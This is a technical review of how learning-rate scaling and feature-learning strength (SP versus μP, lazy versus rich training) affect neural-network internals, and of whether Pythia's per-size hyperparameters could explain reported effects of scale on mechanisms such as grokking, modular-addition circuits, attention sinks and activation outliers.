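Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide on image and synthetic data. The largest stable learning rate fell with width n, roughly as 1/n under squared error and as 1/√n under cross-entropy in deep networks. In two-layer networks, which have no matrix between hidden layers, cross-entropy allowed a learning rate that did not fall with width, as the theory predicts. They also found that in image classifiers trained at a rate of order 1/√n, the effective updates in the hidden layers did not depend on width, while those in the input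 layer shrank as width grew.

Another test compared accuracy under the two losses. If cross-entropy helps wide SP networks by letting them learn features, it should help less under μP, where every layer learns features anyway. In eight-layer networks on two image datasets, the accuracy gap between the losses was larger in SP than in μP. These experiments are good evidence that wide SP networks can learn features under SGD. But language models are trained with Adam, so their exponents are different.

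### Adam, LayerNorm and models up to 1.4 billion parameters

Under Adam, a shared learning rate of order 1/n keeps hidden-layer learning constant, but the embedding's learning shrinks as 1/n. The embedding is a transformer's input layer, so under both optimizers the input layer learns less relative to later layers as an SP network widens.

The logits can still grow with width. Each of the n initial output weights is about 1/√n in size, so if the features change by order one in alignment with these weights, the propagating update to the logits is of order √n. Haas and colleagues suggest that this growth could explain why developers add the z-loss, a penalty that restrains the logits, and that slow embedding learning could explain why the developers of OLMo 2 removed weight decay from the embedding.

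They tested learning rates in language models with the Pythia architecture, up to a width of 4,096 (1.4 billion parameters), trained on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web dataset. Under SGD, the largest stable rate and the best rate both fell roughly as 1/√n, as the theory for hidden layers predicts. Under AdamW, the best rate also fell roughly as 1/√n as long as the LayerNorm parameters were trainable. When they removed those parameters, the exponent moved from about −1/2 towards −1.

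The main trainable parameters in LayerNorm are gains. Each gain multiplies a single coordinate and, like an embedding entry, needs a learning rate that stays constant as width grows. Haas and colleagues conclude that trainable gains stabilize training at higher learning rates, which lets the best rate move towards the one the embedding needs.

A learning rate of order 1/√n would be a compromise between the layers. In a model ten times as wide, the embedding would move 32% as much per step, instead of 10%. The hidden layers would nominally move 3.2 times as much, although LayerNorm would absorb some of that increase. These figures are inferred from the theory and were not measured in the best-rate experiments. In a suite of SP models tuned this way, the hidden layers would move more with width and the embedding would move less, so it is hard to describe the wider models as either lazier or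 richer overall.

### How much the slow embedding matters

Kalra and Barkeshli looked for the part of μP that makes learning rates transfer well from narrow models to wide ones. They trained transformers with all 16 combinations of the four settings in which SP and μP differ under AdamW, at eight widths from 128 to 2,048. For each combination and width, they tried 20 learning rates and 8 strengths of weight decay under two rules for training length, for a total of about 41,000 runs. Every model had 12 layers and a head dimension of 64, and in the main experiments each trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

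They scored each combination on three measures:

- **Predictability error:** The mean squared gap between the observed losses and a fitted formula for loss as a function of width and learning rate.
- **Robustness exponent:** Whether a mistake in the transferred learning rate becomes more costly at larger widths (positive) or less costly (negative).
- **Asymptotic loss gap:** How far the loss at very large width, extrapolated from the fit, lies above that of the best combination.

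SP did better than its reputation suggests. Its robustness exponent was −3.5, against −2.6 for μP, and its asymptotic loss was only slightly worse. But it was less predictable, with an error about three times μP's 0.0034, because training was unstable near the best learning rate.

With a constant learning rate for the embedding and no other change, SP became stable and matched μP on all three measures. Reducing the embedding's learning rate in μP to order 1/n brought the instability back. The last layer's initial variance hardly mattered. Lowering LayerNorm's learning rate in μP had almost no effect, while raising it in SP increased the predictability error about tenfold. So if LayerNorm also learns slowly in Pythia's larger models, the consequences may be small.

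The attention results are harder to interpret. The robustness exponent became positive when Kalra and Barkeshli added μP's attention multiplier to SP (0.51) and also when they removed it from μP (0.88). But the head dimension was always 64, so the two multipliers differ by the same factor of eight at every width. They do not explain why the choice of multiplier affects transfer.

These measures concern the loss rather than the features, but two further experiments give more direct evidence about what the embedding learns. One changed the embedding's learning rate partway through training. Lowering it in μP left a loss gap of about 0.1 to 0.2 at the end of the run, and earlier switches left larger gaps. Raising it early in SP removed the instability and lowered the loss. The embedding's early learning therefore seems to matter most.

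In the other experiment, Kalra and Barkeshli froze the embedding at its random starting values. Under μP, this raised the loss at every width they tested. Under SP, it raised the loss less, and at large widths the model with a frozen embedding reached the same loss as the ordinary one. Training the embedding therefore had almost no effect on the loss of a wide SP transformer, as one would expect if the embedding learns less as width increases. This is the clearest sign in language models that the slowdown has practical consequences, but it comes from runs with a single random seed and a fourteenth as many steps as Pythia's.

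The slow input layer also appears in image networks with no attention or LayerNorm. Their best learning rate under SP drifted with width, and making the first layer learn faster largely removed the drift.

The two groups disagree about how the best shared learning rate scales for SP transformers. Kalra and Barkeshli find that it scales close to 1/n at large widths, while Haas and colleagues find roughly 1/√n in models that also have trainable LayerNorm. The experiments differ in data, learning-rate schedule and tuning of weight decay. Loss curves are also noisy near SP's optimum, which makes the best rate hard to locate. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a suite's published learning rates are a better guide to how it was trained than any general rule for SP.

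### The dispute over alignment

All the hidden-layer exponents above depend on an assumption about how closely a layer's weights align with its inputs. Each of the layer's outputs is a sum of n products, each a weight times an input. If the weights and inputs are unrelated, the products largely cancel and the sum grows as √n, but if they are aligned, it grows as n.

The classical theory assumes that each weight update aligns with the activations it acts on, which is why Adam's hidden-layer learning rate has to fall as 1/n. It also assumes that the initial output weights align with the changes in the last layer's features. Under that assumption, a stable SP network can't learn features.

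In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) questioned both assumptions. They trained tens of thousands of eight-layer transformers at 14 widths, from 128 (9.9 million parameters) to 16,384 (26.8 billion). During training they measured a log alignment ratio, which is 0.5 for unrelated weights and activations and 1 for fully aligned ones. The ratio started at 0.5 everywhere. Under Adam, it peaked in the output layer at between 0.7 and 0.8 for SP and above 0.9 for μP, and it never exceeded 0.8 in the feedforward layers. They concluded that the classical assumptions may be too conservative. With suitable learning rates for each layer, SP can learn features without diverging if the output weights stay unaligned with the feature changes.

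The rule they recommend for SP with Adam keeps the embedding's learning rate constant and lowers the hidden and output rates as 1/n. At 26.8 billion parameters, the SP model's loss was 2.625 with a single learning rate, 2.576 with this rule, and 2.572 with the rule and a tuned constant multiplier for each type of layer. The best μP model of that size reached 2.590. When both had tuned multipliers, an SP model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the largest μP model. This rule differs from a single shared rate mainly in giving the embedding a higher learning rate, the setting that Kalra and Barkeshli later isolated.

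Haas and colleagues accept that the rule works well for language models but reject the explanation. The log alignment ratio compares a layer's full current weights with its full current input, so it mixes the alignment of the weight updates with that of the initial weights, which the theory treats separately. When they measured the two separately in SP transformers trained with AdamW, alignment often declined during training but depended little on width. After about 2,000 batches, the width exponents were much closer to zero than to the −0.5 that a loss of alignment would produce. They argue that the logits do grow with width under the recommended rule, but that cross-entropy loss makes this growth tolerable.

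A log alignment ratio below 1 is also inconclusive because it can occur even when the classical theory's assumption holds. Suppose the products add up to a tenth of the fully aligned value at every width. The sum then grows in proportion to n, as the classical theory assumes, but the log alignment ratio would be 0.67 at width 1,024 and 0.72 at width 4,096. Those values look like partial alignment, and the difference between them would be easy to miss because the ratio changes so much during training.

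Everett and colleagues' learning-rate sweeps are also evidence for alignment in the hidden layers. With learning-rate exponents that assume full alignment, the best base rate barely changed with width (fitted exponents of −0.05 for SP and −0.06 for μP). With learning-rate exponents that assume no alignment, the best base rate fell as width increased (fitted exponents between −0.58 and −0.69), so the assumed scaling had left out most of the dependence on width.

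The disagreement about the output layer is unresolved. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that the logits might grow too slowly to cause problems at the widths they tested. Haas and colleagues find that under the recommended rule the best learning rate falls with width on image and synthetic data, but they can't fully explain why. Their alignment measurements also cover only about 2,000 batches, whereas Pythia trained for 143,000 steps. For hidden layers, both groups provide good evidence for a learning rate of order 1/n under Adam, at least early in training.

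### How far Pythia's weights move

Pythia's checkpoints give more direct but cruder evidence. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, follows the weights of the first release of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At every size, the weights moved far from their starting distribution. The feedforward weights changed from a bell curve to a distribution with heavier tails within a few thousand steps, and the query, key and value weights did so at around step 20,000. The attention output weights, however, stayed close to a bell curve throughout.

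The embedding also learned quickly, as clear correlations among the tokens for digits and letters appeared early and then remained stable. It therefore didn't stay frozen near its random start, at least at these sizes, but this doesn't show whether the embeddings of larger models learned less.

Some differences between sizes did appear. The feedforward weights moved rapidly away from their starting values and were farthest from them between steps 20,000 and 40,000. That distance then tended to fall in small models and level off in larger ones. The AI company Conjecture attributes a similar decline in the size of the weights to weight decay. This explanation is consistent with Pythia's use of lower learning rates for larger models, because a lower rate also weakens the decay applied at each step.

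Conjecture also used singular value decomposition to track the main directions of the weight matrices. In larger models, these directions resembled their final form earlier in training. The post suggests that larger models may form coherent representations sooner, or that they may stay closer to their initialization.

A larger model can stay closer to its initialization without being lazier. In Pythia's smallest model, a typical hidden weight started at about 0.028, and Adam moved it by about 0.001 per step at the peak learning rate, or 3.6% of its starting size. If the 12B model used the same initialization scheme, its hidden weights started at about 0.0088 and moved by 0.00012 per step, or 1.4%. But each hidden unit in the 12B model sums ten times as many weight changes, so its activation can move as much as in the small model even though each weight moves less. A small change in the weights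 may therefore reflect width rather than laziness, so a test of feature learning has to measure activations.

### A layer-by-layer prediction for Pythia

The predictions below are inferred from Pythia's published widths and peak learning rates and the Adam exponents. Each number is the movement per step in the larger model divided by that in the smaller one, so 1 means the two models move equally.

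| Quantity | 70M to 410M | 410M to 12B | 70M to 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations, if updates are fully aligned | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Hidden activations, if updates are unaligned | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Embedding entries | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Embedding entries, relative to starting size | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| LayerNorm gains | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Given the evidence on alignment, the first row is the better estimate for the hidden layers, and its values stay within about a factor of two of constant. The row for relative embedding movement assumes that all sizes used Pythia's documented initialization. If the 12B model used the software library's default instead, the last two values in that row become 0.40 and 0.17. The table also leaves out depth. Larger models have more layers writing into the residual stream, so the stream's total movement may grow even if each layer's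 contribution doesn't.

An embedding that learns more slowly is still far from frozen. At the peak learning rate, an embedding entry in the 12B model could move by its entire starting size in about 75 steps, if every step went in the same direction and the documented initialization applies. With the library's default initialization, it would take about 170 steps. Both are tiny fractions of the run, although rare tokens receive fewer useful updates. Slower learning is more likely to delay the embedding early in training, when the switching experiments suggest it matters most. During that delay, the hidden layers of a larger model would receive token vectors closer to random, which could influence which circuits form first, though no one has tested this in Pythia.

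This suite therefore fully fits the description "larger means lazier" only from 70M to 410M, where every quantity in the table falls. From 410M to 12B, the hidden layers probably learn more per step as the models grow, while the embedding and LayerNorm learn less.

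## Can the strength of feature learning change a network's mechanism at fixed size?

It can, at least in small networks. Changing only how strongly a network learns features can determine when it acquires a general solution and, in extreme cases, whether it acquires one at all. It is less clear that this can replace one working mechanism with another, because the architecture and width also changed in the best-known example.

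Weaker feature learning could have any of these results:

- **Delay:** The network learns the same mechanism later in training.
- **Replacement:** The network learns a different mechanism that gives the same answers.
- **Absence:** The network learns no internal mechanism and relies on its random initial features.

In a model suite, each could pass for an effect of scale.

### Word analogies with and without learned features

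The clearest case of absence comes from Yang and Hu, who compared the kernel and feature-learning limits on Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors. Their network has one linear hidden layer. It averages the words around a gap and learns to tell the missing word from randomly chosen ones. The hidden layer's response to a single word serves as that word's vector.

They tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?", where the right answer is "king". The network takes the vector for "man", subtracts "woman", adds "queen", and picks the remaining word in the vocabulary whose vector best matches the result. The two training sets, text8 and the larger fil9, come from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia.

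| Network | Accuracy, text8 | Accuracy, fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit, infinite width | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| μP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| μP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| μP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The zeros are expected because word vectors stay random in the kernel limit, so the network is effectively picking at random from the 71,291 words in text8's vocabulary. Under μP, quadrupling the width adds only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, so the choice between the two limits matters far more here than width does.

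Random features are useful for some tasks. Yang and Hu also tested networks that see one example each of five handwritten characters and must then classify new ones. A linear network in the kernel limit reached 41.68% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, by training only the weights applied to its fixed features. The feature-learning limit did much better.

### Tuning feature learning with the output scale

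The kernel limit requires infinite width, but changing the output scale can make a network of fixed width lazier or richer. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divide the output of a μP network by a constant γ. In the notation of the earlier derivation, γ = 1/(α√n), so feature movement per step, η₀/(α√n), is η₀γ. Increasing γ moves the network from lazy to rich. μP keeps γ constant as width grows, whereas under NTP γ equals 1/√n, which falls 3.2-fold between widths 512 and 5,120.

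The learning rate has to change with γ, as a model with a single trainable number w shows. All L layers share this weight, which starts at 1:

output = (wᴸ − 1)/γ, with a target of 1

solution: w = (1 + γ)^(1/L)

With five layers, the weight only has to move from 1 to about 1.002 when γ = 0.01, but to about 4 when γ = 1,000. The curvature of the squared-error loss at the solution limits the learning rate to order γ² when γ is small and order γ^(2/L) when it is large. Anyone who changes γ without retuning the learning rate may therefore get a network that diverges or barely trains, and could mistake that failure for an effect of laziness.

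Atanasov and colleagues varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They trained with SGD on fresh data at every step, which rules out overfitting as an explanation. To compare two trained networks, they plotted each network's output for the correct class on held-out images. Lazy networks agreed almost exactly with one another, and rich networks agreed closely with one another by the end of training, but lazy networks did not substantially agree with rich ones.

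Within the rich regime, γ mainly affected timing. With very large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time while the network's features aligned with the labels, then dropped, sometimes in several stages. When time was measured as ηt/γ, where t is the number of training steps, the early loss curves for different large values of γ coincided. Networks with large γ matched or beat those with γ = 1 if they trained long enough, but could do worse if training stopped early. If every model in a suite trains for the same number of steps, some might therefore stop at an earlier point in the same course of training than others. Applying this to language models is an inference, because the experiments used images and compared outputs and representations, not circuits.

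A network's internal measurements can also change while its behaviour hardly does. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on staircase functions, which kernel methods learn poorly. They measured feature-learning strength by how much the neural tangent kernel changed during training. With enough data, the kernel changed more for true labels than for shuffled ones. Setting γ to 0.01, which multiplies the output by 100, removed that difference but left the test error largely unchanged.

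The same parameter changed a measure of superposition, the sharing of dimensions between features. The measure is 1 for a feature with its own dimension and closer to 0 for one that shares its dimension or was never learned. Interpretability researchers could therefore find different internals in two networks that perform equally well, so similar benchmark scores would not show that the scaling rule had left the internals unchanged.

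### Grokking as delayed feature learning

Modular addition allows a closer look at mechanisms because researchers know in detail how trained networks solve it. The task is to output the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face. Networks often grok this task, meaning they fit the training pairs long before they do well on new ones.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it begins lazily, fits the training data with its initial features, and learns useful features only later. They tested this by multiplying the network's output by α and rescaling the learning rate as in the earlier derivation.

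A simpler task shows what changes inside the network. The target is ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β in a D-dimensional input. The output of a network with N hidden units depends on the average of their weight vectors wᵢ and on the matrix

M = (w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_N w_Nᵀ)/N

M starts close to the identity matrix, so the network favours no direction. Feature learning makes M proportional to ββᵀ, which picks out the direction that matters for the task. A network that keeps its initial features can also solve the task, but it needs on the order of D² examples, far more than a network that learns features. With an intermediate amount of data, a large α delays the change in M and therefore delays generalization, and a small α removes the delay. The delay grows with α, and in the limit of infinite α, M never changes and the final test error is poor.

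Kumar and colleagues found the same dependence on α in two kinds of network trained on modular arithmetic. The first was a fully connected network with 100 hidden units that learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the possible pairs. It grokked under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and its weights grew during training, so shrinking weights cannot be the general cause of grokking. The second was the one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), trained with AdamW and cross-entropy loss. Lowering α to 0.15, about a seventh of its value in an unscaled network, almost eliminated the delay in generalization.

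For the transformer, however, Kumar and colleagues report learning curves but do not examine the circuits at each α. Their results are consistent with a delay in learning the same algorithm, but the algorithm could also have changed. They also note that training dynamics under adaptive optimizers such as Adam remain poorly understood.

Weight decay may also affect the timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one, with weight decay able to trigger or speed up the transition. This matters for Pythia because its larger models appear to go through fewer decay timescales. But grokking itself requires repeated training data. With unlimited new data, the training and test losses fall together, so a delay in a language model would more likely show up as a late-forming circuit than as a gap between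 the two losses.

### What a lazy network cannot learn about addition

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that lazy networks can memorize modular addition but generalize badly from limited data. They study a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. If the network is moderately wide, its initial kernel can fit any consistent set of training labels.

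A method with a fixed kernel has difficulty with new pairs because of a symmetry in the task. A randomly initialized network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so renaming the numbers makes the task no easier or harder on average. A fixed-kernel method would therefore have to handle every renamed addition table equally well. Mohamadi and colleagues show that this requires training on at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs, however large p is. With less data, the method's expected squared error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero.

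Ordinary training has the same symmetry, but it can adapt the features to the table it is trained on. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that networks that fit the training data with a large enough margin generalize from on the order of p^(5/3) pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The fraction of pairs needed therefore shrinks as p grows.

Their experiments are consistent with the lazy-to-rich account. The neural tangent kernel hardly changed before the network fitted its training set and changed drastically afterwards. Smaller initial weights could close the gap between training and test accuracy, though they slowed training.

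The proof for lazy networks concerns squared error, but a network with a large squared error can still rank the correct answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds for accuracy. They also shrank the initial weights at a fixed width, whereas Pythia's larger models start with smaller hidden weights to offset the larger number of inputs that each unit sums.

### The Clock and the Pizza

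The main evidence for replacement comes from *The Clock and the Pizza*, in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle.

In the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplication, which attention can perform, since cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the points on a circle that represent the two numbers. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum. The network doubles that angle using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and ordinary feedforward layers can compute the absolute values.

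If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle, the algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest at the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and gives little information about direction. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. A Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle left in its embedding and 91.4% of the time with three. A Clock network with three circles was right 100% of the time.

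Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. In a Pizza network, small changes to the vectors for a and b affect the scores in the same way, and the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. Neither is generally true of a Clock network.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much a network could use attention. At an attention rate of 1, the network uses ordinary attention, and at 0 it gives every token the same constant weight. At width 128, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the rate rose. When they also varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to switch. They suggest this is because feedforward layers gain more from extra width than attention does.

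Their width result has the same confound as a model suite. Every network used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, whatever its width. By the reasoning used for Pythia, the amount a hidden activation can move per step is proportional to the learning rate times the width, so it rises 16-fold between widths 32 and 512, while the movement of an embedding entry stays the same. The wider networks therefore had more capacity and also learned more in their hidden layers relative to the embedding, and either difference could have favoured the Pizza algorithm. The theory does not predict which algorithm the extra movement should favour, because the weights that compute attention would also move more.

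Pythia's 14M, 31M and 70M models have the same arrangement, with one learning rate for three widths.

The phase diagram also covers only some of the networks. About 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other solutions mostly unexplained.

In one network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared. Two networks going through the same stages can therefore appear to use different algorithms if one is further along. Comparing only their final checkpoints doesn't always show whether they learned different algorithms or one is just developing more slowly.

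### Are they one algorithm?

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave the first remainder are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that leave the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists. In a trained network, each neuron responds to a and b as a wave of some frequency, and is active for a set of answers that are near one another at that frequency. Neurons with different frequencies are active for different sets, and the correct answer is the one in all of these sets.

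A few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network scores each answer by summing one cosine per frequency, with frequencies chosen at random. McCracken and colleagues prove that the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their transformers.

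McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock, Pizza and fully connected networks with one to four layers, over a range of hyperparameters. Solutions with a single frequency are rare and appear only at the edge of the range searched. Training settings can therefore affect the solution, but the general scheme seems stable across the settings that work well.

Architecture also affected how many frequencies a network used. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and no separate embedding learns roughly p/2 of them (29 for p = 59). Adding a trainable embedding or more layers reduced the number sharply.

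Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, grouped all the neurons that contribute to one representation and compared the resulting shapes across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with uniform attention and networks with trainable attention use the same algorithm and have geometrically and topologically equivalent representations.

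Part of this dispute is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the features in very different ways, much as two programs can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured, including the errors on opposite pairs, still exist at this lower level. Many studies of scale in language models also work at this level, since they examine which attention heads matter. A training setting could therefore change their results without changing the abstract algorithm.

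### How large were these changes compared with Pythia's?

Most of these experiments changed their settings far more than Pythia's scaling rule does. The table's Pythia figures are inferred from the published widths and learning rates. For experiments that changed the output scale, the table gives the change that a tenfold increase in width would cause under NTP, which is only a rough guide because Pythia used SP and Adam.

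| Experiment | Setting changed | Size of change | Comparable change across Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | Kernel or feature-learning limit | Infinite | No equivalent |
| Image classifiers | Output scale | 10¹⁰-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Staircase functions | Output scale | 100-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Grokking in a transformer | Output scale | 6.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Clock and Pizza | Learning rate × width | 16-fold | 2-fold |
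| Clock and Pizza | Attention rate | From none to full | No equivalent |

The transformer that grokked is the closest match to Pythia. Its delay almost disappeared after a 6.7-fold change, and the learning rate of Pythia's embedding falls by a similar factor, 8.3, from the narrowest model to the widest. The most plausible effect of Pythia's scaling rule is therefore to delay a mechanism. The rule could also replace one mechanism with another where the two are nearly equally easy to learn. It is unlikely to prevent a mechanism from forming, because none of the Pythia models is close to the kernel limit.

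The modular-addition experiments do not show whether feature-learning strength changes the mechanism. Kumar and colleagues varied the strength but did not examine the transformer's circuits, while Zhong and colleagues classified the learned algorithms but kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed.

### Attention sinks in language models

For language models, the most direct evidence concerns attention sinks. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of the token's meaning. It takes up attention that wouldn't be useful on other tokens.

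Gu, Pang and colleagues trained small language models under different settings and measured the attention sinks that formed (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). Models trained with small learning rates had weaker sinks, and weight decay encouraged sinks. An optimization setting can therefore change a recognizable internal pattern in a language model of fixed size. However, these results show a change in the strength of the pattern, not that a head took on a different function.

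The learning-rate result does not carry over directly to Pythia. Lowering the rate at a fixed width reduces movement in every layer, but in Pythia's larger models the greater width roughly offsets the lower rate in the hidden layers. The weight decay result may apply more directly, because decay per step is probably weaker in those models. If sinks respond to decay per step, Pythia's scaling rule would tend to weaken them as models grow, apart from any effect of model size itself.

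## Which reported effects of scale on mechanisms could come from the scaling rule?

The scaling rule could explain most of the reported effects, at least in part. It most easily explains findings about how quickly larger Pythia models settle, because lower learning rates and weaker weight decay would have much the same effect. It is less able to explain which heads or neurons do a particular job, and least able to explain why the same algorithm appears at several sizes. None of the Pythia studies retrained the models with other settings, so every explanation based on those settings is inferred from published values.

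### A precedent: activation outliers

Researchers first attributed outlier dimensions to scale but have since had to revise that explanation. These are a few hidden dimensions, found in some language models, with far larger activations than the rest. They interfere with quantization, which here means storing weights and activations as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. The integers must span the whole range of values, so a few huge values leave little precision for the others.

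In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues reported that large outliers appear systematically at about 6.7 billion parameters. But quantization badly damaged OPT-175B and did little harm to BLOOM, which is about as large, so Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) asked in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* whether size was the cause. They trained one architecture from scratch many times, varying weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout and the 16-bit number format.

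At 6 billion parameters, quantization reduced performance on eight tasks by 0.09% when the weight decay was 0.1 and by 1.36% when it was 0.001. Training in fp16 instead of bf16, which covers a wider range of numbers, also made models more fragile. In a typical attention layer, quantization introduced 6.9 times as much error into the activations. Before quantization, nearly all the variants performed about equally well, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the difference.

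Ahmadian and colleagues then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with the best settings. Quantization changed the largest model's average score by less than 0.3%. They conclude that outliers are not an inherent product of scale.

Size still seems to matter. The 410-million-parameter models lost very little performance from quantization, which is why the study moved to 6-billion-parameter models. The settings may therefore determine whether a large model develops a problem that small models avoid anyway. The evidence is also more about quantization error and the spread of activations than the number of outliers, because the usual count of outlier dimensions did not track the models' sensitivity to quantization.

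Two of these settings vary within Pythia. Decay per step is 8.3 times weaker in the largest model than in the smallest, and only the 1.0B model used bf16. If the results carry over, Pythia's scaling rule would widen the spread of activations in larger models and narrow it in the 1.0B model. Decay would probably have only a modest effect, since it varies much less in Pythia than the 100-fold range Ahmadian and colleagues tested.

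Later work supports both points. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a modified transformer block that kept outliers small at 7 billion parameters without increasing the loss. *S2D* (2026) reports that outliers became more severe from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three image-and-text models with successively more training. CLIP and SigLIP also use different loss functions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the amount of training either.

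### How quickly models settle

The finding by Diehl Martinez and colleagues that small models settle later is among the most exposed. The similarity scores behind it, from five models between 70M and 2.8B, are values of linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

A and B are the centred activations at an earlier checkpoint and at the last one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the activations have the same geometry, up to rotation and rescaling. The 2.8B model already scored well above the two smallest models after 20% of training.

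Weight decay could produce a difference in this direction. The table shows how much of a weight's value at the 20% point would remain at the end of training if decay alone acted on it, based on Pythia's learning-rate schedule and both published decay values.

| Model | Share remaining, λ = 0.1 | Share remaining, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 60% |
| 160M | 5% | 74% |
| 410M | 22% | 86% |
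| 1.4B | 36% | 90% |
| 2.8B | 44% | 92% |

With the larger value, which is probably the right one, the small models must rebuild almost all of their weights after the 20% point, while the 2.8B model retains nearly half of its weights. Random movement would add to the difference, because the unaligned part of an update moves a hidden activation in proportion to the learning rate times √n. That product is 2.8 times as large in the 70M model as in the 2.8B model.

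Neither effect has to change the activations much, because the gradients may rebuild the same features as decay erases them. Small models may also settle late because they lack capacity, and their performance tends to get worse late in training. But the scaling rule predicts the observed direction for two separate reasons, so the finding is weak evidence for an effect of size alone.

The scaling rule is less likely to explain a related finding. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured the effective rank of each layer's weights, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially. Within a single model, attention layers that settled early tended to keep a high effective rank. The correlation was 1.00 in the 70M model and 0.73 in the 2.8B model. All layers of a model share one learning rate and one decay coefficient, so differences in the scaling rule between sizes cannot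 create a correlation between layers of the same model.

Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in circuits. They compared the components in each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints and saw fewer abrupt changes in larger models. The scaling rule could also explain this result, since smaller steps and weaker decay would make heads more likely to keep their roles.

**Slower learning in the largest models.** Tigges and colleagues also tracked how quickly models up to 12B learned the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary. Models from 410M to 2.8B learned it fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it about as quickly as the 160M model.

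The learning rate alone explains this poorly, because it falls by almost half between 410M and 2.8B without slowing learning, and by only another quarter between 2.8B and 6.9B.

Initialization is a more interesting candidate, because the two largest models may not have used Pythia's documented schemes. If both used the software library's default instead, their hidden weights started about twice as large as under the documented scheme, and training would take longer to overwrite them. But a general delay should also have affected two other tasks, choosing a pronoun and choosing a later year, and the largest models did not fall behind on either.

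The scaling rule partly counteracts another reported effect of scale on timing. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token, in nine random seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. These heads emerged around step 1,000 at every size, but in larger models they tended to emerge slightly earlier, strengthen faster and reach a higher peak.

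From 70M to 410M, the peak learning rate falls 3.3-fold and the hidden layers change less per training step. Both changes would probably make the heads form later, so the effect of size may be larger than it looks. From 14M to 70M, the learning rate stays the same, but each hidden activation can change four times as much per step in the wider 70M model, which could make the heads form earlier.

A simpler possible explanation for the higher peak is that the larger model has more heads. Trott recorded the strongest head in each model, out of 24 in the 14M model and 384 in the 410M model.

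### The shift from induction heads to function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt found the shift towards function-vector heads in tests on 19 tasks. They gave each model ten examples of a task and one new case, and disabled chosen heads by replacing their outputs with their average outputs. Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap somewhat, so when they disabled one kind, they spared the top 2% of the other.

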